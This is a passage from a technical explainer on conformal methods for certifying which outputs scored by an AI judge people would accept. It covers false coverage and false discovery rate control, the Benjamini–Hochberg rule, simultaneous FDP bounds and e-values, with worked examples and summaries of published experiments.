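When there are few labels, this protection often rejects judges that meet the limit. A judge that disagrees with people on 5% of the top answers is well within the limit, but it fails the exact test 72% of the time. The company could instead publish the bound on the disagreement rate, whatever it turns out to be. After four disagreements in 50 answers, the bound is about 15%, so the company could state, at δ = 0.10, that people would accept at least 85% of answers scoring this high.

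#### Why the binomial bound is valid here

The binomial calculation is valid even though the company set the cut-off after seeing the data, because the cut-off depends only on scores. Suppose the labelled answers are independent draws, separate from the pool. The pool's scores determine the cut-off without revealing any human labels. Given that cut-off, the labelled answers above it are independent draws from all answers that score that high, and each has the same probability of disagreement. The number of disagreements is therefore binomial.

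The bound also has to apply to the answers the company keeps. If K is fixed beforehand, these are a random sample from the same high-scoring group, so the bound limits their expected disagreement rate. The actual rate among 1,000 kept answers will differ from the expected rate by chance, typically by a percentage point or less. If the company instead cut the list at a convenient gap in the scores, the bound would still hold for answers above the cut-off in general, but the kept answers would no longer be a random sample of them.

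The bound no longer holds if the labels influence the cut-off. This would happen if the company found three disagreements among its 50 reference answers and lowered K until only one disagreement remained. To try several values of K, the company can list them in advance and use fixed-sequence testing, as it did for confidence thresholds.

### The false coverage rate

Many papers on selection state their guarantee for the whole list of selected items. The false coverage rate (FCR) is the expected fraction of selected items whose prediction sets miss the true label, where the fraction is zero if the list is empty. Benjamini and Yekutieli introduced the FCR in 2005 for confidence intervals, with a simple correction that gives each interval the stricter error level αK/m when the user selects K of m items.

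For the company, this level is 0.10 × 1,000/10,000 = 0.01, applied to all 500 labels. The conformal threshold moves to position ⌈501 × 0.99⌉ = 496, so the set is {agree} only if at most 4 of the 500 labelled answers disagree. JOMI also tolerates 4 disagreements, but counts only those among the 50 top-scored answers. The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction ignores where in the ranking the disagreements fall, so it must allow for all of them being at the top. A judge that disagrees on 4% of all answers would almost never pass under this correction, even if it made no mistakes in the top tenth.

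Bao and colleagues proved that the correction keeps the FCR of conformal sets below α when the cut-off does not depend on the calibration set. They then compared it with their own method, which calibrates only on items above the cut-off. In each of 1,000 simulated datasets, they built 90% prediction intervals for the 60 top-ranked of 200 new items, using 200 calibration items. The results for a linear model were:

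| Method | FCR (target 10%) | Average interval width |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 15.3% | 9.9 |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli correction | 4.9% | 15.1 |
| Calibration above the cut-off | 9.7% | 12.1 |

In a nonlinear model, the three rates were 17.7%, 7.0% and 9.8%. The uncorrected error was larger in the house-price data that Bao and colleagues also studied, where nominal 90% intervals covered only 61.5% of the selected outcomes. Calibrating on selected items raised coverage to 91.4%.

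#### When one guarantee implies the other

When K is fixed, selection-conditional coverage implies FCR control. Each selected answer is miscovered with probability at most α, so the expected number of miscovered answers among the K selected is at most αK. Dividing by K gives an FCR of at most α.

The implication can fail when the number of selected answers varies. Jin and Ren construct an example with two answers. At α = 0.10, the rule selects both answers about 82% of the time and returns sets containing every label, which cannot miss. It selects only the first answer about 9% of the time and only the second about 9% of the time, and in both cases it returns an empty set, which always misses. Given that it was selected, each answer is missed with probability 9/(82 + 9), or about 10%, as the guarantee allows. But about 18% of the lists consist entirely of misses and the rest contain none,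 so the FCR is about 18%. For any α, the FCR in this example is 2α/(1 + α), which is almost twice the target for small α.

The misses in this example all fall on short lists, where each miss is a larger fraction of the list. A company that keeps every answer above a fixed score, rather than a fixed number of answers, should therefore not assume that selection-conditional coverage also controls the FCR. Jin and Ren show that it does if the coverage guarantee also holds given the number selected. To get this guarantee, the company includes a calibration answer in the reference set only if the swap also leaves the length of the list unchanged.

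FCR control doesn't imply selection-conditional coverage either. If the pool contains one answer, an ordinary conformal set has an FCR of at most α under any selection rule, because cases where the rule selects nothing count as zero. For the same reason, FCR control doesn't solve the company's problem with the 50 labels. Calibration sets that certify nothing add no error to the average, so they can keep it low even when a few others certify a poor judge.

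#### Reporting only informative sets

The selected answers get different prediction sets if the misfit uses the judge's probability for each label. Reporting only the informative sets then raises the error rate within the list, as reporting only the single-label sets does in ordinary split conformal prediction.

*Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control* (Gazin, Heller and colleagues, 2024) presents a procedure for this problem. The user first defines which prediction sets are informative, such as those that exclude "reject". The procedure then has three steps.

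1. For each answer, find the smallest error level at which its prediction set becomes informative.
2. Apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard rule for testing many hypotheses at once, to these levels to decide which answers to report.
3. Rebuild the set of each reported answer at the level α × (number reported)/(number considered).

Every reported set is then informative, and the FCR of the reported list is at most α. But the company can no longer fix K in advance, because the data determine how many answers it can report. With two labels, the procedure is close to conformal selection, which chooses outputs by applying a multiple-testing rule to rank-based p-values.

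The third step can be as strict as the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction when the procedure reports only a small part of a large pool. Gazin and colleagues therefore offer a second version that first removes unpromising items from both the pool and the calibration set. The correction is milder because its denominator counts only the remaining items. However, the removal step uses up part of the calibration set, and the second version was slightly worse than the first in some classification problems.

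### The HIV-screening experiment

Jin and Ren tested top-K selection on 41,127 compounds from an HIV drug screen. They trained a small neural network on a random fifth of the compounds to predict whether a compound is active, then split the rest evenly into a calibration set and a test set of about 16,450 each. They trained the network 10 times and made 100 random splits each time, for 1,000 runs. In each run they selected the K compounds with the highest predictions and, separately, the K with the lowest, with K ranging from 20 to 15,000.

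Ordinary conformal sets had the wrong error rate at both ends of the ranking, but the direction of the error depended on the misfit. When the misfit was one minus the predicted probability of the label, as in the company's example, the sets missed the true label too often for the highest-ranked compounds and less often than allowed for the lowest-ranked. The pattern was reversed when the misfit was the APS (adaptive prediction sets) score, which adds up the predicted probabilities of the labels from the most likely one down to the label in question.

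The definitions of the two misfits suggest why. If most compounds are inactive and easy to recognise, the first misfit is close to zero for most of the calibration set, so the threshold is too low for the harder compounds at the top. By contrast, the simplest form of APS gives a correct prediction a misfit equal to the network's confidence in it, such as 0.99 for a prediction made with 99% confidence. Compounds at the bottom of the ranking, which the network confidently predicts to be inactive, therefore have large misfits even when the network is right. At a nominal error level of 80%, the ordinary APS sets for these compounds were empty. The overall guarantee still held because the sets for other compounds contained the true class often enough to compensate.

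A company therefore can't tell from the ranking alone whether its uncorrected sets have coverage above or below the target for its top outputs, because changing the misfit can reverse the answer on the same data. JOMI's sets met the target in every setting with both misfits. With APS, their coverage was noticeably higher than the target, and the randomised version removed this excess.

The method did well, but the experiment had far more labels than most users of AI judges will have. The calibration set was as large as the test set, so the reference set contained about K compounds on average. Even for K = 20, the excess-coverage bound was about five percentage points. If the company kept 20 of its 10,000 answers, its 500 labels would give it a reference set of about one answer.

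## How does conformal selection decide which outputs to certify?

The company applies JOMI to a list it has already chosen. If the labels show too many disagreements, the company keeps its 1,000 answers but can't certify them. With conformal selection, the company first sets the share of bad outputs it will tolerate, and the method then builds a list that meets this limit on average. The list may contain most of the pool or be empty.

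A bad output is one that people would reject. The false discovery proportion (FDP) is the fraction of bad outputs in one certified list, or zero if the list is empty. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of the FDP over repeated draws of the calibration set and the pool. Conformal selection keeps the FDR at or below α. If the judge accepts every output on the list, the judge and people disagree on exactly the bad ones, so the FDR is the expected disagreement rate.

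### Conformal p-values

Jin and Candès run one hypothesis test for each output in the pool. The null hypothesis for output j is that people would reject it, and the method certifies the output when there is enough evidence against this hypothesis. The evidence is a conformal p-value, a rank-based measure of how surprising the output's score would be if people would reject it:

p_j = (1 + number of calibration outputs that people rejected and that score at least as high as output j) / (N + 1),

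where N is the size of the calibration set. Calibration outputs that people accepted count only in the denominator. If 99 calibration outputs include two rejected ones that outscore output j, its p-value is 3/100.

To see why the p-value is valid, put output j in a line with the N calibration outputs. The rejected outputs come first, from the highest score to the lowest, and the accepted ones follow. Under exchangeability, and with no tied scores, output j is equally likely to have any of the N + 1 places. If people would reject output j, its p-value is its place divided by N + 1. For any level t, therefore,

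P(p_j ≤ t and people would reject output j) ≤ t.

This bound covers the two events together, which makes it weaker than the usual property of a p-value. When the null hypothesis is true, an ordinary p-value is at most 0.05 no more than 5% of the time. Suppose people reject 10% of outputs and the judge's scores are pure noise. With a large calibration set, the p-values are then spread evenly between 0 and about 0.10, so half of the rejected outputs have a p-value below 0.05. The joint probability is still only 5%, because people reject only 10% of outputs. A company therefore shouldn't read a conformal p-value of 0.05 as strong evidence about a single answer.

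### The Benjamini–Hochberg rule

The Benjamini–Hochberg rule makes the p-value cut-off depend on how many outputs pass it. A fixed cut-off of 0.10 would not keep the FDR at 10%. In a pool of 1,000 outputs, it could let through about 100 bad ones on average, which would be about half of a list of 200.

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most αk/m.
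3. Certify the k outputs with the smallest p-values. If no k qualifies, certify nothing.

The rule amounts to a cut-off on the judge's score. Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, write it as the lowest cut-off at which

(1 + rejected calibration outputs above the cut-off) × m/(N + 1) ≤ α × (pool outputs above the cut-off).

The left side estimates how many bad outputs in the pool are above the cut-off by scaling up the count from the calibration set. The method certifies the longest list whose estimated share of bad outputs is at most α.

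With a pool of 50 outputs, 99 calibration labels and α = 0.10, the smallest possible p-value is 1/100 = 0.01, which an output gets by outscoring every rejected calibration output. To certify a list of k outputs, the largest p-value on the list must be at most 0.10 × k/50, so even a list whose p-values are all 0.01 needs at least 5 outputs. Four such outputs can't be certified on their own, however high their scores. If one rejected calibration output lies above the cut-off, the largest p-value rises to 0.02 and the list needs at least 10 outputs. Each further rejected calibration output above the cut-off raises the minimum by five.

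Here is one invented outcome, in which people rejected 20 of the 99 calibration outputs.

| Rejected calibration outputs above the cut-off | Largest p-value on the list | List length needed | Pool outputs above the cut-off | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 5 | 4 | fail |
| 1 | 0.02 | 10 | 14 | pass |
| 2 | 0.03 | 15 | 17 | pass |
| 3 | 0.04 | 20 | 19 | fail |
| 4 | 0.05 | 25 | 22 | fail |

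If no lower cut-off passes, the method certifies 17 outputs, including the top four, which failed as a separate list. Fixed-sequence testing would have stopped at the first row and certified nothing. The Benjamini–Hochberg rule can search all the cut-offs and keep the loosest one that passes because its FDR guarantee accounts for the search.

A Bonferroni correction, which limits the probability of even one bad output on the list, would require a p-value of at most 0.10/50 = 0.002 for each output. That is impossible with fewer than 499 labels. Jin and Candès found that the correction certified almost nothing in their simulations.

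For the company's 500 labels and 9,500 unlabelled answers, the shortest list that conformal selection can certify at α = 0.10 has 190 answers. For a list of 950, at most four rejected calibration answers can score in the list's range, the same number that JOMI allowed among 50 reference answers. If there is a fifth, JOMI certifies nothing at that list length, whereas conformal selection could still certify the top 800 if only three rejected calibration answers score that high.

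### Why one calibration set can serve every test

Every p-value uses the same calibration set. If the company happens to draw few high-scoring rejected answers, all the p-values are too small at once. The Benjamini–Hochberg rule controls the FDR for independent p-values, but these are not independent.

The Benjamini–Hochberg rule still controls the FDR despite the dependence among these p-values, because they satisfy a condition called positive regression dependence on a subset (PRDS), which Angelopoulos and colleagues describe. Roughly, PRDS means that a larger p-value for a true null hypothesis doesn't make the other p-values less likely to be large. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) proves that conformal p-values satisfy PRDS in outlier detection, where the method looks for items that don't come from the calibration distribution. Jin and Candès adapt the result to outputs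 with unobserved labels.

They give a second proof that needs only exchangeability, so it applies when a company labels a random sample of its own pool. The proof bounds how much a single output j can add to the FDR. Suppose people would reject output j, the method certifies it, and no scores are tied.

1. Put output j in a bag with the N calibration outputs, and line them up as before, with the rejected ones first. The p-value of output j is its place in the line divided by N + 1.
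2. Recompute the p-value of every other pool output by counting the rejected outputs in the whole bag that outscore it, without adding 1. An output that scores below j keeps its p-value, because j now supplies the 1. An output that scores above j gets a slightly smaller p-value, but it was already on the list. The list therefore stays the same.
3. Set the p-value of output j to zero. This doesn't change the list either, since j was already on it. The list length L now depends only on the contents of the bag and the rest of the pool, and not on which member of the bag came from the pool.
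4. To get onto the list, output j must have had a place among the first αL(N + 1)/m in the line. All places are equally likely, so the probability of this is at most αL/m. A bad output on a list of length L adds 1/L to the FDP, so output j adds at most α/m to the FDR.

Together, the m outputs add at most α, as the theorem states. As in split conformal prediction, the guarantee holds however poor the judge is. A poor judge gives high scores to some rejected outputs, so the lists are short or empty unless the pool has so few bad outputs that even a random list would pass.

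However, the company must fix the scoring rule and the acceptance standard without looking at the calibration labels. It can break ties at random, as it does for JOMI.

### Why accepted outputs belong in the denominator

An alternative p-value uses only the rejected calibration outputs, so its denominator is the number of rejected outputs plus one. In the example with 20 rejected outputs among 99, the smallest possible p-value would rise from 1/100 to 1/21, or about 0.048. The shortest list the method could certify would grow from 5 of the 50 outputs to 24.

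Jin and Candès show that the alternative never certifies more outputs than their version, and that the loss is largest when people accept most outputs. In their HIV data, where about 97% of molecules are inactive, the alternative selected almost as many molecules as their version at a 10% target, averaging 24.8 compared with 26.5. On a small dataset of job applicants, the alternative found far fewer of the qualified ones. A company whose customers accept most answers is closer to the job applicant case.

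The alternative has a stronger guarantee because it controls the FDR for any fixed pattern of good and bad outputs in the pool. The standard version relies on the calibration set and the pool having the same underlying share of bad outputs. A company that expects this share to rise might accept the alternative's shorter lists.

In the HIV data, where good items are rare, controlling the FDR also meant missing most of them. At the 10% level, conformal selection returned about 26 of some 8,200 molecules. On average, 9.6% of these were inactive, compared with about 80% of the molecules picked from ordinary conformal sets. Its power, the expected share of good items that it certifies, was only about 8%. Raising the target to 50% increased the list to about 240 molecules and the power to 41%.

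### Conformal Alignment

Gui and colleagues brought this method from drug discovery and job hiring to the outputs of foundation models, the large pre-trained models that generate text or images. They use "alignment" for any property the user wants an output to have. They start with a reference set of outputs whose alignment is known. They use part of it to train an alignment predictor, which estimates the probability that an output is aligned, and keep the rest as the calibration set. The predictor takes the place of the AI judge, and the remaining steps follow Jin and Candès.

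In the main experiment, the language models OPT-13B and LLaMA-2-13B-chat answered trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. Each model generated 20 answers per question, and the first was the candidate for certification. The predictor was a logistic regression whose inputs included the model's own estimate of how likely the answer was to be true and several measures of how similar the 20 answers were. Gui and colleagues selected from pools of 500 answers and averaged the results over 500 runs.

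The FDR stayed at or below the target throughout. At a 5% target, the method certified up to half of LLaMA's correct answers but almost none of OPT's. About half of OPT's answers were wrong, compared with at most a quarter of LLaMA's.

Gui and colleagues also tested a shortcut that a company might use with an AI judge, certifying every answer that the model itself gave a probability of at least 1 − α of being true. This exceeded the target FDR because the model was overconfident. It also certified fewer of the correct answers than conformal selection did, so the model's probabilities ranked the answers poorly too. For OPT, the similarity in wording among the 20 answers, used alone, predicted correctness much better.

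#### How many labels the experiments used

Gui and colleagues used reference sets of 100, 500 or 2,000 questions. They split each set into 20% for tuning, 50% for training the predictor and 30% for calibration. The Benjamini–Hochberg rule determines the shortest list that could be certified from a pool of 500 using each calibration set.

| Reference set | Calibration set | Shortest list at α = 0.05 | Shortest list at α = 0.10 |
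|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 323 | 162 |
| 500 | 150 | 67 | 34 |
| 2,000 | 600 | 17 | 9 |

With 30 calibration labels and a 5% target, each run certifies either at least 323 of the 500 answers or none. An average power of 30%, for example, could therefore come from certifying most of the pool in some runs and nothing in the others. This fits the finding that larger reference sets raised average power only slightly, mainly at strict targets, but made the FDP and power more stable from run to run.

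Gui and colleagues conclude that a few hundred reference items are enough, which is reasonable for someone who wants to certify a large part of a pool. The conclusion does not extend to a company that wants to certify only its top 1%, because the smallest share that 150 calibration labels can certify at a 5% target is about 13% of the pool, whatever the pool's size. If the company has a ready-made judge, it has no predictor to train and can use all its labels for calibration.

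#### Labels from automatic checks

None of these experiments used human verdicts on the outputs. For the trivia questions, an answer counted as correct if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer. One question asked which club Sally Bowles works in in the film *Cabaret*. The reference answer was "KitKat", and the automatic check marked LLaMA's answer, "Kit Kat Klub", as wrong. The predictor gave that answer a score of 0.505, above the cut-off of 0.388 in that run, so it counted as a false discovery, although most people would accept it.

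In the second task, a model wrote reports on chest X-rays. A program called CheXbert converted both the generated report and the radiologist's report on the same image into 14 yes-or-no findings. A generated report counted as aligned if at least 12 of the 14 findings matched. The FDR again stayed at its target, but power was lower than for the trivia questions. Using 500 reference reports gave satisfactory results.

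Under this standard, a report that misses a collapsed lung but gets the other 13 findings right counts as aligned. The certificate limits the share of reports that fail the 12-of-14 check, which may differ from the share a radiologist would reject. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that CheXbert's scores can differ from human evaluation and suggest repeating the work with human labels. The theorem would apply to human labels unchanged, but the method's power with them is untested and could be lower, because people's verdicts may be harder to predict than word overlap.

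### Certifying outputs on several conditions

Suppose a company wants answers that are both accurate and polite. If it certifies one list for accuracy and another for politeness, each at an FDR of 10%, the FDR among the answers on both lists can be much higher than 10%. For example, suppose each list has 100 answers, with 10 inaccurate answers on the first and 10 impolite answers on the second, and the lists share 50 answers. If those 50 include all 10 inaccurate answers and all 10 impolite ones, and no answer is both, then 20 of the 50 are bad, or 40%.

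Hao, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Condition Conformal Selection*, study this problem for numerical outcomes that must fall between a lower and an upper limit. In simulations with a 30% target, making a separate list for each limit and keeping the items on both gave an FDR of 37.7%. Tightening each list with a Bonferroni correction reduced the FDR to 10.8%, but power fell from 94% to 60%. Their method instead runs a single selection, with a score that is best when the prediction lies well inside the range, and had an FDR of 28.7% and a power of 98%. For outcomes that may satisfy either of two conditions, merging two separate lists also gave an FDR above the target, so they apply the Benjamini–Hochberg rule once to the p-values for both conditions together.

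A simpler option is for the company to ask its raters for one label meaning "accurate and polite" and run ordinary conformal selection on it. This is valid, but it needs a score that predicts the combined label well. When Hao and colleagues trained a model directly on a yes-or-no label for the range, power was only 21%.

They also tested their method on two collections of text, to find moderately toxic passages for human review. At a 30% target, the FDR was about 29% on both, and the method found 58% and 51% of the passages it was looking for. Another test selected questions about images on which human annotators partly agreed. At the same target, one of the two predictors gave an FDR of 26% and a power of 59%. None of these tests involved an AI judge scoring a model's answers, and a list in which 30% of outputs are bad would be little use to most companies. The tests are stronger evidence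 that the FDR control works on text than that the lists would be long at a 5% or 10% target.

*SafeImpute* (He, Ai and colleagues, 2026) applies the same procedure outside language models, to decide which estimates of missing laboratory results are reliable enough to release to clinicians.

### What FDR control leaves open

The FDR is an average over repetitions, but the company has only one list. Suppose people would reject 15% of the answers in the top tenth of the company's pool. By the same binomial calculation as for JOMI, about 11% of calibration sets would contain four or fewer rejected answers among the roughly 50 labelled ones in that range. With any of those calibration sets, the method would certify at least 950 answers, and people would reject about 15% of the top 950. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* acknowledges that a practitioner committed to one calibration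 set may want a stronger guarantee than this average.

Empty lists keep this average low, as they do for the FCR:

FDR = P(list is not empty) × (average FDP of the lists that are not empty).

If half of all calibration sets lead to an empty list, the other lists can have an average FDP of 20% while the FDR is 10%. If people would reject every output in the pool, any list is entirely bad, and the guarantee only ensures that the method issues one for at most 10% of calibration sets. A company that gets a short list from a model it has reason to distrust therefore can't assume that only about 10% of the list is bad.

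#### Two ways to average

The FDR also gives every list equal weight, whatever its length. Suppose the method returns a list of 10 with no bad outputs half the time and a list of 90 with 18 bad outputs the other half. The FDPs are 0% and 20%, so the FDR is 10%. But over many repetitions, 18% of certified outputs are bad. This 18% is the marginal FDR, the expected number of bad outputs divided by the expected number certified. It is closer to what customers experience, since more of them receive answers from the long lists.

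Gui and colleagues defend their choice of the FDR by noting that no method can control the marginal FDR when every output is bad, because it is then 100% for any method that ever certifies something. Researchers studying selective prediction more often limit the error rate among accepted answers. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes two such methods for language models. COIN sets its threshold with an upper confidence bound, much as Jung and colleagues do for AI judges, and limits the error rate with high probability. LEC limits it in expectation, which allows it to accept more answers. Because a 10% limit can mean different things, a company comparing certificates should check which error rate each one limits.

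#### No statement about a named output

An FDR of 10% limits the expected share of bad outputs across the whole certified list, so an individual output can have less than a 90% chance of being acceptable. In the example with 17 certified outputs, the last three qualified when the cut-off moved below the second rejected calibration output. Based on the calibration set, each such step adds about half a bad output on average (50/100), which makes the estimated bad share among these three roughly one in six. The estimated share for the whole list is lower, at 1.5 in 17 or about 9%, because the outputs ranked above them are stronger.

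Jin and Ren apply JOMI to a list chosen by the Benjamini–Hochberg rule to get a statement for each selected output. This takes more work than for a top-K list because swapping a calibration output into the pool changes the calibration set that all the p-values share, so a single score cut-off no longer determines the reference set.

The list-wide average can also look good when the judge puts a few badly overrated answers at the top. If people would reject only 4% of the company's answers, even the lowest-scoring answer in the pool has a p-value of about 0.04. At α = 0.10, the method then certifies all 9,500 answers, even if the top 100 are all bad.

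## Does the guarantee survive a further choice from the certified list?

In general, it doesn't. Suppose conformal selection always returns a list of 20 answers with an FDR of 10%, so people would reject two of them on average. The company has room for two answers and takes the two that the judge scored highest. If the judge badly overrates the bad answers, they sit at the top of the list, and the company keeps only bad answers even though the FDR of the full list is still 10%.

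Geneticists often run into this problem when they remove redundant findings from a list. Katsevich, Sabatti and Bogomolov (2018), in *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control*, give a small example in which such a filter doubles the FDP from 1/6 to 1/3. They note that a limit on the probability that the list contains any bad items still holds after filtering, since removing items from a list can't add bad ones. That limit is much harder to meet, as seen with the Bonferroni correction.

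Focused BH works for a filter that the user fixes in advance. It divides the estimated number of bad items by the number of items left after filtering. In the earlier example with 50 outputs and 99 labels, the list of 17 had an estimated 1.5 bad outputs, or about 9%. If a filter for near-duplicates left 10 of the 17, the estimate would be 15%, and the list would fail at α = 0.10. The proof assumes ordinary p-values, so it doesn't automatically cover the weaker conformal p-values.

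Many users want to see the list before they decide what to keep. They may also want to change α after seeing it, for example by moving from 5% to 10% because the list at 5% is empty. Changing α this way also breaks the guarantee. In an extreme case, the pool holds one answer, the company has 500 labels, and people reject every answer. The pool answer's p-value is then equally likely to be any multiple of 1/501 up to 1. If the company always certifies that answer and reports the smallest α that allows it, the reported level averages about 50%, while the true FDP is always 100%. The ratio of the true FDP to the reported level averages about 6.8.

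### A bound for every list length at once

Song, Jin and Candès (2026), in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, let the user look first by bounding the FDP at every p-value cut-off t simultaneously:

P(FDP(t) ≤ bound(t) for every t) ≥ 1 − δ.

With probability at least 1 − δ, no bound is wrong, so it doesn't matter which cut-off the user picks or why.

The number of outputs below a cut-off is known, so the task is to bound how many are bad. Song and colleagues do this with an "oracle" p-value, which the company could compute only if it knew every human label. A pool output's oracle p-value is its place among the calibration outputs, lined up as before with the rejected outputs first, divided by N + 1. For a bad output, this equals its ordinary conformal p-value. A good output comes after all the rejected calibration outputs, so its oracle p-value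 is at least as large as its ordinary one.

The key lemma is that, for every t,

number of bad outputs with p-value ≤ t  ≤  number of outputs with oracle p-value ≤ t.

Every bad output counted on the left also counts on the right, because its two p-values are equal. The two sides are equal as long as t is below roughly the share of calibration outputs that people rejected.

The company can't see the right-hand side, but it knows the distribution of this count. Under exchangeability, the pool and calibration outputs are in random order in the line, however good the judge is and however many outputs are bad. The company can therefore simulate the count without real data.

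1. Draw N + m random numbers. Treat the first N as the calibration set and the rest as the pool, and compute the p-values.
2. For each t, find the fraction F(t) of these p-values that are at most t. On average, F(t) equals t.
3. Record the largest value of (F(t) − t)/√(t(1 − t)) over a range of cut-offs, such as 0.01 to 0.99. The square root allows for the fact that F varies less near 0 and 1.
4. Repeat this B times, add one infinite value to the results, and take their (1 − δ) quantile, T.

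The curve G(t) = t + T√(t(1 − t)) then lies above the real oracle curve over the whole range with probability at least 1 − δ. This probability exceeds 1 − δ by at most 1/(B + 1), so with a few thousand simulations it is very close to 1 − δ. Outside the range, the method keeps G constant on the left and sets it to 1 on the right. The pool contains at most mG(t) bad outputs with p-values up to t.

#### Why the user may choose K after looking

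A higher judge score never gives a larger p-value, so lowering the score cut-off produces the top-scored lists of every length. If p_K is the p-value of the output ranked K-th, the bound for the top K is

FDP(top K) ≤ m × G(p_K)/K, for every K at once.

Song and colleagues replace the 1 in the p-value's numerator with a random number between 0 and 1. This can reorder outputs that fall between the same two rejected calibration outputs. Keeping the 1 when computing p_K preserves the order of the scores. The bound stays valid because p_K is then at least as large as every randomised p-value in the top K.

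The user can also tighten the bound by comparing lists. Suppose the formula gives an upper bound of 20 bad answers in the top 100 and 35 in the top 110. The longer list has only 10 more answers, so it can contain at most 30 bad ones.

The same reasoning covers subsets that aren't top-scored lists. If at most 20 of the top 100 answers are bad, any 50 of them contain at most 20 bad answers, or 40%. For any 20 of them, the bound is 100%, which is uninformative. For outlier detection, *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (2023) gives a lower bound on the number of true outliers in any subset, valid for all subsets at once.

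#### How tight the bound can be

With only 500 labels, the company faces a limit on how tight any such bound can be at the very top of the ranking. Since 95% of the answers are unlabelled, the probability that the 44 highest-scoring rejected answers among all 10,000 are all unlabelled is just over 10%. The pool would then hold 44 bad answers that outscore every rejected calibration answer, and the labels would not reveal them. At δ = 0.10, G must therefore allow for at least 44 bad answers even when no rejected calibration answer ranks above the cut-off. A bound of 10% needs a list of at least 440 answers, compared with 190 for conformal selection, which controls only the average.

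A larger pool doesn't help much. The variance of F(t) is approximately t(1 − t) × (1/m + 1/(N + 2)), which follows from a formula Song and colleagues derive. With N = 9,500 unlabelled answers and m = 500 labels, about 95% of the variance comes from the labels.

If the range of cut-offs starts at 0.01, G stays constant below that point, and the bound allows for more than 95 bad answers among 9,500 even at the strictest cut-off. The company would then learn almost nothing about its top 100, so it should start the range lower, and it has to choose the starting point before it sees the data.

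Song and colleagues tested the bound on 30,060 pairs of drugs and disease targets. They trained a small neural network on 20% of the pairs to predict how strongly each drug binds to its target, calibrated on another 20% and tested on the remaining 60%. A pair counted as good if its binding strength exceeded the 80th percentile among training pairs with the same target. At δ = 0.10, the bound stayed above the true FDP at every cut-off in 92 of 100 runs, close to the intended 90.

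They also simulated an analyst who wants to select at least 5% of the test pairs. The analyst runs the Benjamini–Hochberg rule at 5% and raises the level in steps of 5 percentage points until the list is long enough. The final level understated the true FDP, while the simultaneous bound consistently stayed above it. The bound was loose at the chosen cut-off because it has to hold at all the others too.

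### Choosing the error level with e-values

An e-value is a non-negative statistic whose expectation is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true, so a large value is evidence against the hypothesis. *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates* (Zhu and Simeone, 2026) uses e-values to attach an error level to every top-scored list, and lets the user choose a list after seeing all the levels.

They give each output a weight that rises with its predicted chance of being good. For an AI judge, the weight could be (score/(1 − score))^γ, where γ is a number fixed in advance. Calibration outputs that people accepted get a weight of almost zero. If w_j is the weight of pool output j and W is the total weight of the calibration outputs, the e-value is

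E_j = (N + 1) × w_j/(W + w_j).

The e-value compares output j's share of the total weight with an equal share of 1/(N + 1). If people would reject output j, it is exchangeable with the rejected calibration outputs, so its expected share is no larger than any of theirs. A large e-value means that output j outweighs the rejected calibration outputs, which is unlikely if people would reject it.

The reported level for the list of the top k outputs is

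α̂_k = m/(k × E_(k)),

where E_(k) is the smallest e-value on the list. This comes from the e-BH procedure, the counterpart of the Benjamini–Hochberg rule for e-values, which certifies k outputs at level α when the k-th largest e-value is at least m/(αk).

#### Why the level can depend on the data

Let E*_j be the oracle e-value, computed with output j's true label. Its expectation is exactly 1 under exchangeability, and it equals E_j if output j is bad.

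1. Every output on the list has an e-value of at least m/(α̂k), so α̂kE_j/m is at least 1.
2. Each bad output on the list adds 1/k to the FDP, which is therefore at most α̂E*_j/m.
3. Summing over the list, and then adding the non-negative terms for all other outputs, gives FDP/α̂ ≤ the average of E*_j over the whole pool.

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the list or on α̂. It limits the ratio for every list at once, and its expectation is 1, so

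E[FDP/α̂] ≤ 1

for whichever list the user picks. P-values don't allow this argument because it would need the expectation of 1/p to be finite, and for a uniform p-value it is infinite. With 500 labels it is finite, but it can reach 6.8, as in the one-answer pool.

The proof also works for a subset that isn't a top-scored list. The company puts the subset's size and smallest e-value into the formula. Removing half the answers at random roughly doubles the reported level.

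Zhu and Simeone cap α̂ at 100%, but the proof requires the level before the cap. If the pool is a single bad answer that the company always keeps, the uncapped ratio equals the e-value, which averages 1. The cap raises every ratio below 1 to 1, so the average exceeds 1. A company can avoid this by treating any list whose uncapped level exceeds 100% as uncertified.

#### What the reported level guarantees

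Fischer and Sechidis (2025) explain in *Choosing the nominal level post-hoc with knockoffs using e-values* that E[FDP/α̂] ≤ 1 is ordinary FDR control if the level is fixed. When the level varies, α̂ stays inside the expectation, so the inequality is no longer ordinary FDR control. Zhu and Simeone describe the average reported level as an approximate upper bound on the FDR, which is accurate when α̂ varies little.

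It can be poor otherwise. Suppose half the lists have no bad outputs and the method reports 10% for them, while the other half are entirely bad and it reports 50%. The ratio is 0 in the first case and 2 in the second, so its average is 1 and the guarantee holds. But the FDR is 50%, while the reported levels average 30%.

The guarantee is also weak for any one list. It implies that the FDP is at least ten times the reported level in no more than 10% of repetitions, so a company that wants 90% confidence can conclude only that the FDP is below 30% when the reported level is 3%. Zhu and Simeone prove that the probability of the FDP exceeding α̂ by more than any fixed margin approaches 0 as the calibration set and the pool both grow, but the company can't tell from this how near 0 that probability is with 500 labels.

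#### What it costs in power

The earlier example, with 50 pool outputs and 99 labels, shows the drawback. Suppose γ = 3, the two highest-scoring rejected calibration outputs have scores of 0.85 and 0.82, and the other 18 have a total weight of 100. The pool outputs ranked 4th, 14th and 17th have scores of 0.90, 0.84 and 0.80.

| List length | Smallest α at which Benjamini–Hochberg accepts this cut-off | Smallest e-value | Reported level α̂ |
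|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.5% | 65.9 | 19% |
| 14 | 7.1% | 27.8 | 13% |
| 17 | 8.8% | 14.5 | 20% |

Conformal selection at a fixed α of 10% certified all 17 outputs, but the e-value method gives a level of 20% for the same list. The e-value method never gives a lower level than the one in the second column. If r rejected calibration outputs score higher than output j, each has at least as much weight as j, so j's e-value is at most (N + 1)/(r + 1), which is one divided by its p-value.

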